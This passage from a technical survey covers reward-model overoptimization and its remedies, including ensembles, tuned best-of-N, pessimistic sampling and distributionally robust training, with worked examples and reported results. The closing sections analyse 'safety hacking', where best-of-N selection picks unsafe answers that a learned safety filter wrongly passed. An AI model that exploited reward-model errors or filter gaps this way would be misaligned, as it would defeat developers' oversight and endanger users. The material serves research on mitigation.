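Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, introduced the average, the minimum and the variance penalty, the three rules that the entropic formula unites. They note that averaging is not cautious, because an answer can still be selected if one ensemble member greatly overrates it. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer.

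The table shows how the rules can differ with five reward models.

| Answer | Scores | True value | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 15, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Among the first three answers, averaging picks answer 2 because one model overrates it, and taking the minimum rejects answer 3 because one model underrates it. The variance penalty picks answer 3, the best of the three, but with a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.1 it would have picked answer 1. When answer 4 is available, every rule picks it because all five models make the same error.

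Averaging reward models works better than taking their minimum when the errors are normal and independent. In the normal model with N = 100, the answer picked using a single reward model has an average value of 1.77. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 2.29, while taking their minimum raises it to only about 2.1, because the minimum discards most of the information in the other scores.

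If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five of them gives an answer worth 1.98, and averaging infinitely many gives one worth 2.05. An optimism of 1.02 remains even with infinitely many models, because averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share.

According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that ensembles reduce over-optimization, both in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning, but that members can share failure modes. They also found that taking the minimum of the members' scores can do worse than taking the average when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles work better when the members come from separate pretraining runs than when they share one.

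Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* proposes sharing one language model among the members, giving each its own linear output layer, and taking the minimum of their scores. This takes little more compute than a single reward model, but if the shared model represents a bad answer and a good one in nearly the same way, every output layer will give them similar scores.

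### Choosing how many answers to draw

Another remedy is to stop optimizing before the true reward falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the stopping point from a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true scores.

Their method, HedgeTune, first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-N has a percentile with density N × u^(N−1), so if answers at percentile u have an average true reward of r(u), the winner's average true reward is

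f(N) = ∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

HedgeTune finds the N at which the slope of f is zero. For example, suppose the true reward equals the percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above that. Then f(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1). It is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 at N = 4, and drops to 0.07 at N = 50.

Khalaf and colleagues also tune *soft* best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A low λ makes the choice nearly random, and a high λ gives ordinary best-of-N. A third method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. When the scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward, so it approximates KL-penalized reinforcement learning without any training.

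One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the relation between proxy and true reward reversed in the top 5% of proxy scores. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with the right λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Another test used small reward models trained on labels from a larger gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning found the peak in gold reward when there was one. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best policy was the reference policy.

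Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, f either moves in only one direction or has a single peak or trough. This would make the search easy, but the theorem needs a further condition. In the example with inflated scores, the true value rises, falls and rises again, and it would still do so if true values were limited to between −10 and 10. A search for a point of zero slope could then return the trough.

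HedgeTune also needs true scores for rare answers, which are hard to collect in sufficient numbers. Estimating f near N = 1,000 requires the true rewards of answers in the top thousandth, and a calibration set of 5,000 answers contains only five of them. When people or a stronger model can supply enough labels, the method directly measures the quality of the choice. It uses data on true rewards instead of worst-case assumptions, so it is not a form of DRO.

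### Chi-squared pessimism while sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty to the selection of sampled answers. This limits the harm from over-optimizing the learned reward, without labels for tuning N, the number of samples.

As before, let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference answers. Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some good policy from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N compared with the good policy is at most

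C/N + ε√N

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems, best-of-N cannot do substantially better than this rate at any N.

Their own algorithm has a regret of about ε√C, or 0.03 in this example, if the developer sets the strength of the penalty, β, to about ε/√C. No algorithm that sees only samples, their probabilities and their scores can guarantee a better rate. It works as follows:

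1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over the answers equals 1. This quantity is the answer's weight.
3. Go through the answers in random order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose five answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.47, and the first three answers have weights of 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67. The algorithm aims to return them with probabilities of 53%, 33% and 13%, and never returns the other two. With β = 0.05, the probabilities for the first two answers are 90% and 10%. Best-of-N would always return the first answer.

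The weight also limits how much more likely an answer can become than under the reference policy. This limit is at most about 1/β, however many answers the developer draws, whereas in best-of-N it is N. Drawing more samples therefore cannot push the algorithm's regret above its guaranteed bound. With a KL penalty, the same sampling procedure would allow a factor of up to about exp(1/β) and would need about that many samples. For β = 0.1, the factor could reach about 22,000 instead of 10.

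Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with known answers: school arithmetic (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, for each of four reward models. "Pessimistic" means the chi-squared algorithm, and "best-of-N" uses N = 8,192.

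| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm did better in eight of the twelve cases, but the error margins overlap in every case except OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues report results for its best β but did not tune N. The results support the claim that pessimism prevents a large loss when the reward model is weak and the sample is large, but they do not establish that it beats best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N.

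Huang and colleagues offer a reason for the small differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, the best policy can spread its probability evenly over the correct answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already nearly optimal. They expect a larger advantage when answers vary in quality by finer degrees than right or wrong, as with the correctness of whole proofs.

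### A penalty for each answer

The chi-squared penalty depends on how much a policy favours an answer, not on whether the answer looks suspicious. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this makes the penalty too conservative, because it also discourages unusual answers that the reward model scores correctly. They instead give each answer its own penalty.

They train a second network on ordinary answers from the reference policy to predict the reward model's internal features. The network should predict well for answers like those it has seen and badly for strange ones. The penalized score is

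reward score − λ × squared prediction error

which amounts to DRO with a separate margin for each answer. Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, this penalty can catch an answer that every reward model would overrate, provided the answer is unusual. It can't catch a bias toward something common, such as a confident tone.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

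| Selection rule | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combined rule at N = 512 beats the reward model at its own best N. Using the reward model with a smaller N could not have produced this gain, so it is stronger evidence than Huang and colleagues' results that the rule selects better answers. The correct answers are known, so the result also does not depend on a gold reward model.

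The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems. On the two harder benchmarks, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer, which replaces the reward estimate rather than correcting it. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, the combined rule's accuracy still fell by more than a third from its peak by N = 512.

Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking, probably because ordinary answers follow the format. A simple format check might also have caught it.

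The strength of the penalty mattered, but it did not need precise tuning. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the prediction error on the same scale and varied the share of weight on the penalty. In one set of runs on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no weight on the penalty, 76.0% with 40%, 81.0% with 80% and 79.8% with 100%. Accuracy reached at most 74.9% when the predictor had to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. A more powerful predictor also did worse, because it could predict the features of unusual answers too.

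The rescaled and mixed score has no natural unit, so it ranks answers without promising a particular value.

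## Experiments on training with robust objectives

Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in the learned reward much further than best-of-N sampling can, so several groups have built DRO into the training objective. Some put the ambiguity set around the learned reward, where the optimizer's curse arises. Others put it around the preference data or the prompts, which protects against a different problem.

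### Uncertainty from the last layer

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) introduced AdvPO, an early attempt at training with a robust objective. AdvPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

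A reward model usually computes its score in two steps. A large network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers e, the *embedding*, and a last layer adds these numbers up with weights φ. AdvPO trusts the embedding and treats only the weights as uncertain. To record which embeddings the training data contain, it computes the matrix

M = cI + Σ e eᵀ

where the sum runs over all training answers, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new answer with embedding e is

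b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b sets the size of the ambiguity set. For example, suppose embeddings have two entries, and the training data contain 100 answers with embedding (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). With c = 1, a new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10b, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.71b. The calculation needs only one reward model, so it is much cheaper than an ensemble.

The ambiguity set contains all weights φ for which (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) is at most b², where φ̂ are the learned weights. AdvPO compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the policy's worst-case advantage over the reference responses is

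φ̂·g − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

AdvPO maximizes this quantity, minus the usual KL penalty. A policy whose average embedding matches that of the reference responses pays nothing for uncertainty.

The penalty applies to the policy's average embedding, so errors on different answers can cancel. In the example, answers at (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have an uncertainty of 0.71b. An error in the second weight raises one answer's estimated reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, so a policy that gives each answer half the time has an uncertainty of only 0.10b (leaving out the reference responses). Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than a penalty on each answer's own uncertainty.

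However, the uncertainty computed from the matrix M can be too low. If both answers in every pair have the same amount of some feature, the comparisons contain no information about its weight, but the feature still adds to M and gets a low uncertainty.

In a first test, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward to label comparisons for training 7-billion-parameter proxies. They made 30% of the labels wrong and left out the KL penalty. With PPO, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the policy closer to its starting point. The uncertainty estimate also rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three smaller models tracked this gap less reliably on one of the two datasets.

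A second test used human preference data and compared the final policies' answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair once in each order, and three people decided when its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue, wins | Dialogue, losses | Summaries, wins | Summaries, losses |
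|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| Penalty on each answer's uncertainty | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

On summaries, AdvPO led both PPO and the version of AdvPO without reference responses by 57 points. This suggests that the ambiguity set alone added little there and that much of the lead came from the reference responses. Comparing AdvPO with PPO that also uses reference responses best isolates the effect of the ambiguity set. If those two policies were equally good, AdvPO would lead by at least as much as it did by chance about 6% of the time on dialogue and 10% on summaries. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that the ambiguity set gives a real but modest gain.

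Part of that gain may come from how the checkpoints were chosen. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which favours over-optimized policies. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint with a high proxy reward where uncertainty was not still rising. They also chose b² from four values (1, 5, 10 and 15) by watching training, without requiring the set to contain the true weights with a stated probability. The worst-case score can therefore help find a better policy, but a developer could not rely on it as a bound.

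### Robust value and robust regret

AdvPO measures a policy against fixed reference responses. Wang and colleagues instead measure it against the best policy available under each reward in the ambiguity set. They compare this objective with standard DRO in theory and in training.

Suppose a prompt has possible answers with learned scores r₁, r₂, …, and a policy gives answer i with probability πᵢ. If an adversary may change the scores by a total of δ, the worst-case value is

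Σ πᵢ rᵢ − δ × max πᵢ

As with the two-asset portfolio, the penalty depends only on the largest probability, so the best policy splits its probability evenly among the m highest-scoring answers, for some m. The policy's worst-case value is the average score of those answers minus δ/m.

For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 with δ = 0.5, this gives 0.50 for one answer, 0.65 for two and 0.43 for three. Standard DRO therefore chooses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even though the first answer has a higher score than the second.

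To make the policy's *regret* large, the adversary should make it miss a good answer. Compare the policy with always giving answer i. If the adversary raises the score of answer i by δ, the policy gains only πᵢδ, so its regret grows by δ(1 − πᵢ). Lowering another answer j adds πⱼδ, which is never more. The worst-case regret is therefore

maximum over i of: rᵢ − Σ πⱼ rⱼ + δ(1 − πᵢ)

In the example, suppose the policy gives the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Compared with always giving the first answer, the worst-case regret is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.7(1 − p). Compared with always giving the second, it is −0.2p + 0.5p = 0.3p. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.7. The third answer scores too low to matter, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

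| Policy | Probabilities | Estimated value | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Standard DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret version | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Standard DRO has a higher worst-case regret here than the nominal policy, so protecting against low value can increase worst-case regret. Both robust policies begin to hedge when δ exceeds 0.2, the first answer's lead. Standard DRO then jumps to an even split, while the regret version shifts gradually and still gives the first answer 90% of the time at δ = 0.25.

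Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, the regret version's true value is at least as high as that of standard DRO. But under this assumption the nominal policy is at least as good as either, because it always gives the best answer. The theorem therefore shows that the regret version loses less true value than standard DRO when no correction is necessary. If the proxy ranked the two answers wrongly, and the second were worth 1.0 and the first 0.8, the true value would be 0.90 for standard DRO, 0.86 for the regret version and 0.80 for the nominal policy.

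The regret version can do much worse than standard DRO when the reward model greatly overrates one answer. Suppose nine ordinary answers have an estimated and true reward of 1, and a strange answer has an estimated reward of 4 but a true reward of 0. With δ = 4, standard DRO gives all ten answers equal probability, for an average true reward of 0.9. The regret version always gives the strange answer, for a true reward of 0. The adversary could raise the reward of any ordinary answer, so hedging would mean spreading probability over all nine, which would lower the estimated reward too much. The regret version starts to hedge only when δ exceeds 27, while standard DRO starts at 3.

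Wang and colleagues' general regret bound for standard DRO depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which is the main advantage of pessimism in offline learning. Their bound for the regret version depends on the difference between the best policy and every other policy that could be optimal under some plausible reward. This second bound can be smaller if all those policies resemble the best one, but much larger if one of them relies on answers that the data barely cover.

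### From the theory to a training run

The training method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rates each answer relative to the group's average score. In the regret version, the answer with the highest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ, where rᵢ is the answer's score and πᵢ is its probability under the policy, gets a bonus of δ. This makes high-scoring answers more likely if the policy rarely gives them. Standard DRO instead subtracts δ from the score of the most probable answer.

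A group contains only a few of the possible answers, so it may not include the one that should get the bonus. Wang and colleagues tested a "hard" version, which gives the whole bonus to the best answer in the group, and a "soft" version, which spreads it over the group. In the soft version they report, δ also grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, because reward errors tend to grow as the policy drifts.

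The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which wrote answers of up to 128 tokens to prompts from a dialogue dataset. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, which Wang and colleagues had trained further on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by a larger reward model, the gold model. The proxy and gold models preferred the same answer in 85.7% of 5,000 new pairs. No method used a KL penalty.

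The table shows the highest gold reward that each method reached, averaged over five training runs, and the proxy reward at the same point. Both are improvements over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | Proxy minus gold | KL divergence at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 1.15 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 1.53 | 38.8 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 1.76 | 33.3 |
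| Regret version, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.25 | 29.1 |
| Regret version, soft | 1.43 | 2.53 | 1.10 | 32.5 |

Four other defences, including an ensemble average and an ensemble with a variance penalty, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. The ensembles used five small language models, so their weak results are little evidence of how ensembles of stronger reward models would perform.

Standard DRO had a lower gold reward than PPO and a wider gap between proxy and gold rewards. The gap does not measure optimism exactly, because the proxy and gold rewards come from different models with their own scales. It also does not test DRO's guarantee, which applies to the worst-case score rather than the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues do not report worst-case scores, so their experiment tests only the quality of the policy.

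They attribute DRO's low gold reward to excessive pessimism, but excessive pessimism should have lowered its proxy reward too. At about the same KL divergence, DRO gained slightly more proxy reward than the soft regret version but ended up with little more than half as much gold reward. Penalizing the most probable answers may have pushed the policy toward unusual ones, where the proxy is less reliable.

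### How much the comparison can show

Standard DRO with a radius of zero is GRPO, which reached 1.27. DRO's low score therefore shows that the radius used was wrong for this task, not that every radius would have done worse than GRPO.

The default radius of 40 was very large for a group of 16 answers, since the improvements in reward were only 1 to 3 points. If those 16 were the only possible answers, the exact DRO policy would give them all equal probability unless the lowest score was more than 2.5 points below the average. At that radius, DRO gives the policy almost no incentive to favor good answers. The exact regret policy would still favor them slightly. If all scores were within 2.5 points of the average, it would give an answer one point above the average a probability of 8.75%, compared with the uniform 6.25%.

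Wang and colleagues tuned the regret version much more widely than standard DRO, for which they describe no such search. With a growing radius, they tried five growth rates for the hard version and for the soft version at each of four degrees of smoothing, 25 settings in all. They also tried several fixed radii. They used the gold model to help calibrate and tune the regret version, though never to update the policy, and they mention only one set of 512 held-out prompts. The published figures come from later runs with the chosen setting, which removes some of the bias from picking the best of many noisy results but not the advantage of more tuning.

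The reported peak is the highest of about 61 measurements, because each run had 300 updates and was measured before training and after every fifth update. Selecting the highest overstates every method's result somewhat, though averaging five runs reduces the effect. More importantly, a developer without the gold reward may miss the peak.

The hard version follows the theory most directly, but it peaked below both PPO and GRPO. The whole advantage comes from the soft version, whose bonus may be far smaller than intended. If all 16 answers have equal scores and equal probability, the published formula gives each a bonus of 2.5 points at a radius of 40. But if the least likely answer has a millionth of the group's total probability and scores differ by at most two points, no answer's bonus exceeds 0.002 points with the smoothing that Wang and colleagues chose. A radius ten times as large would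 still leave it below 0.02. Answers of 128 tokens can easily differ this much in probability, because the log-probabilities need to differ by an average of only 0.11 per token. In such groups, the soft version is nearly identical to GRPO, and its lead of 0.16 would need another explanation.

The results with other proxies fit the idea that robustness matters only when the proxy is flawed. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, all methods gave similar results. With the original small proxy, which agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimization was stronger and the methods differed more. But all these tests again use a reward model in place of people, so they can't detect a flaw that the proxy and gold models share. A policy with half a billion parameters may also find fewer such flaws than the much larger models developers train today.

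### Robustness to different users and prompts

Several other methods put the ambiguity set around the data. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) aim to keep a model working when the prompts or tasks differ from those in its training data. They measure this difference by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. They make the reward model robust to distributions within a given distance of the preference data, and the policy robust to distributions within a given distance of the training prompts.

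To see what the first ball does, suppose the data contain only comparisons between two answers, and people prefer the first 80% of the time. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training (with β = 1) gives the first answer a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can reduce the 80% to 70%, which lowers the lead to 0.85. This shrinkage is equally strong whether the 80% comes from ten comparisons or ten thousand. With a radius of 0.4, the adversary can eliminate the lead from any majority up to 90%.

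In tests with a model of 2 billion parameters, the ordinary reward model averaged 72.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. A radius of 0.2 raised the average slightly, to 72.9%, but a radius of 0.4 lowered it to 61.0%. The smaller radius raised accuracy on reasoning from 66.8% to 71.4% but lowered it on difficult chat comparisons from 45.0% to 42.5%.

Mandal and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and measured how often a policy assigned higher probability to the better of two answers. On two datasets different from the training data, a radius of 0.1 raised this share from 66.9% to 68.1% and from 59.9% to 61.6%, though most other radii made little difference. Because this test uses existing answers, it doesn't measure the quality of the answers the policy writes, or whether gold reward falls as training continues.

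Two further projects mainly address changes in whose preferences count, for example when users come from a different region than the raters. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats λ times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) as the reward of answer y and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Xu and colleagues minimize the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein or KL ball around the recorded prompts, answers and preferences.

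Xu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one reward model, then evaluated them on different reward objectives. They report that ordinary DPO got worse when the training and evaluation rewards differed, and that both robust versions did better. These experiments test a change from one set of preferences to another rather than a growing gap between the estimated and true reward.

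*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared balls to REBEL. REBEL samples two answers from the current policy and adjusts the policy so that the change in their log-probabilities matches the difference in their reward scores. Sahu and Wells report that the robust version, DRO-REBEL, outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods on three benchmarks, including new mixtures of preferences.

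Sahu and Wells also prove that the error in the policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes up to four times as many comparisons. This rate matches ordinary RLHF and improves on the n^(−1/4) that Xu and colleagues had proved, which requires up to 16 times as many. Both results concern how fast training approaches the ideal robust policy, not whether that policy has a higher true reward than the nominal one.

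*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies DRO to parts of answers. The method splits each answer into spans at tokens to which the policy had assigned low probability, which often mark a new step of reasoning. The adversary then shifts weight toward the spans with the highest training loss. With a chi-squared ball, this again amounts to penalizing the standard deviation, in this case of the loss across spans.

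The aim is to keep performance steady when problems change in wording, language or difficulty. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly. The baseline uses the same token-level rewards but no adversary.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 |
| Chi-squared ball | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 |
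| KL ball | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 |

Checking whether answers are correct is a better test than scoring them with a second reward model, but each figure comes from a single training run. On 500 problems, the difference between 18.0% and 22.4% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, the robust versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%, compared with 80.2% for the baseline, so robust training didn't help when there was no distribution shift. Adding the same adversaries to PPO without token-level rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH-500 from 17.0% to 15.8% or less. Jin and colleagues do not compare proxy with gold reward, so their results can't show whether the adversary reduces over-optimization.

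### Shifted data and selected errors

Distribution shift and over-optimization have different causes, although Sahu and Wells write that distribution shift is "also known as overoptimization". Xu and colleagues distinguish changes from outside, such as drifting user preferences, from changes that training causes when the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. In over-optimization, which belongs to the second kind, the policy moves toward particular answers because their scores are too high.

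A ball around the prompt distribution does not correct the optimizer's curse. If there is only one prompt, the adversary has no other prompt to shift probability toward, so the robust policy is the same as the nominal one. The curse still arises in full if that prompt has many possible answers. With several prompts, the adversary can put more weight on those where the policy scores badly, but it cannot change the learned score of any answer.

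In DRO-REBEL, a KL or chi-squared adversary could even increase the harm from errors in the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward gives a strange answer a score of 4 and a better, ordinary answer a score of 1. Training pushes the policy to reflect this 3-point difference. If the policy doesn't yet do so, the pair has a high loss and the adversary gives it more weight, which makes the policy follow the incorrect scores more closely.

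Robustness to shifts in the preference data may still help indirectly by shrinking the learned rewards, as robust regression does. But reweighting comparisons can't provide evidence about answers that nobody compared, and it can't remove a preference that all raters share.

### Distilling a family of reward models

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch and colleagues (2025) return to uncertainty about the reward. *Distillation* means training a policy so that λ times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) matches the scores of an explicit reward model, up to a constant for each prompt. To allow for errors in the reward model, they use a family of reward models and choose the policy with the best worst-case result.

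For a reward model r, the quantity to maximize is the policy's average reward minus the reference policy's average reward, minus λ × KL(π, π₀). The best policy for r, which we can call πᵣ, has the value

λ × KL(π₀, πᵣ)

If the family includes all weighted averages of its members, we can swap the maximum and the minimum. The adversary then picks the r with the smallest value, so the robust policy is the πᵣ closest to the reference policy in this sense.

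Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C equal probability, and λ is 1. Two reward models both score A at 1 and C at 0, but one scores B at 3 and the other at −3. Optimizing against the first model alone produces a policy that answers B 84% of the time. The robust policy gives A 49%, B 33% and C 18%. It leaves B at exactly its reference probability, because one model scores B above average and the other below, but still shifts probability from C to A.

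Fisch and colleagues report that distilling from a family of reward models made policies more robust to changes in the distribution of preference annotations. Mandal and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the family, and the choice determines which errors the method can correct. For example, if the two models had scored B at 2 and 3 when its true reward was 0, the robust policy would still give B 67% of the time.

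## Choosing by noisy safety estimates

Developers often treat safety as a constraint instead of adding it to the reward. They discard the answers that a learned safety model flags, then pick the answer with the highest reward score among the rest. Optimism about the reward remains, and selection can now also favour answers that the safety model wrongly passed.

### Selection among false passes

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and a test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. About 902 safe and 5 unsafe candidates pass, so 0.55% of those that pass are unsafe. If reward were unrelated to safety, the passing candidate with the highest reward would also be unsafe 0.55% of the time.

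Now suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and that unsafe candidates average 3 points more than safe ones. (A full answer to a dangerous request may look much more helpful than a refusal.) The highest reward averages about 3.2 among the 902 safe candidates and 4.2 among the 5 unsafe ones, and the candidate with the highest reward overall is unsafe about 90% of the time. If unsafe candidates averaged 2 points more, it would be unsafe almost half the time, and if they averaged 1 point more, about 8% of the time.

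A better test helps less than one might expect. If it passed only 1% of unsafe candidates, the winner would still be unsafe about 19% of the time, even though only 0.055% of the candidates that pass would be unsafe.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call this failure safety hacking and prove that it can become nearly certain even when both learned models are very accurate on average. Suppose a share ε of sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score slightly higher than every safe answer. The answer selected from N samples is then unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This probability is 95% when ε = 0.001 and N = 3,000.

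Unsafe answers can be chosen more often as the number of samples grows, even when their average reward is lower. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, among the answers that passed, safe ones had an average score of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the unsafe scores had five times the standard deviation. The chosen answer was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

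The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to judge which answers were actually unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both reward models ranked the same filtered answers, so the difference came entirely from their rankings. A reward model that scores safe answers higher can therefore partly compensate for a filter that lets unsafe answers through.

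### A margin on estimated harm

The simplest correction requires an upper confidence bound on harm, not just the estimate, to be below the limit. If harm lies between 0 and 1 and the analyst has t independent observations of each of K options, an option passes if

average observed harm + √(ln(K/a) / (2t)) ≤ limit

With probability at least 1 − a, every option that passes is then truly within the limit, so the guarantee still holds when we select among them by reward. For a = 0.05 and 1,000 observations, the margin is 0.039 for one option and 0.070 for a thousand. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bound of this form, whose logarithmic term grows with the number of constraints and training episodes.

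Unlike a fixed margin on the reward, a fixed margin on harm can change the choice, because it changes which options are allowed. In the worked example, suppose safe candidates have a true harm of 0 and unsafe ones 2.93. Suppose also that the test measures harm with normal noise of standard deviation 1. A cutoff of 1.64 then gives the original pass rates. Lowering the cutoff to −0.16 passes only 0.1% of unsafe candidates and 44% of safe ones. The winner is now unsafe about 2.5% of the time, and the best safe reward drops from 3.2 to 3.0. Rejecting more than half of the safe candidates lowers the best reward only slightly because the highest of 413 draws is almost as high as the highest of 902.

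This works because the false passes come from independent noise. Suppose instead that the test rejects 45 of the unsafe candidates but cannot distinguish the other 5 from safe ones. With the stricter cutoff, about 2 of those 5 still pass on average, and the winner is unsafe about 70% of the time.

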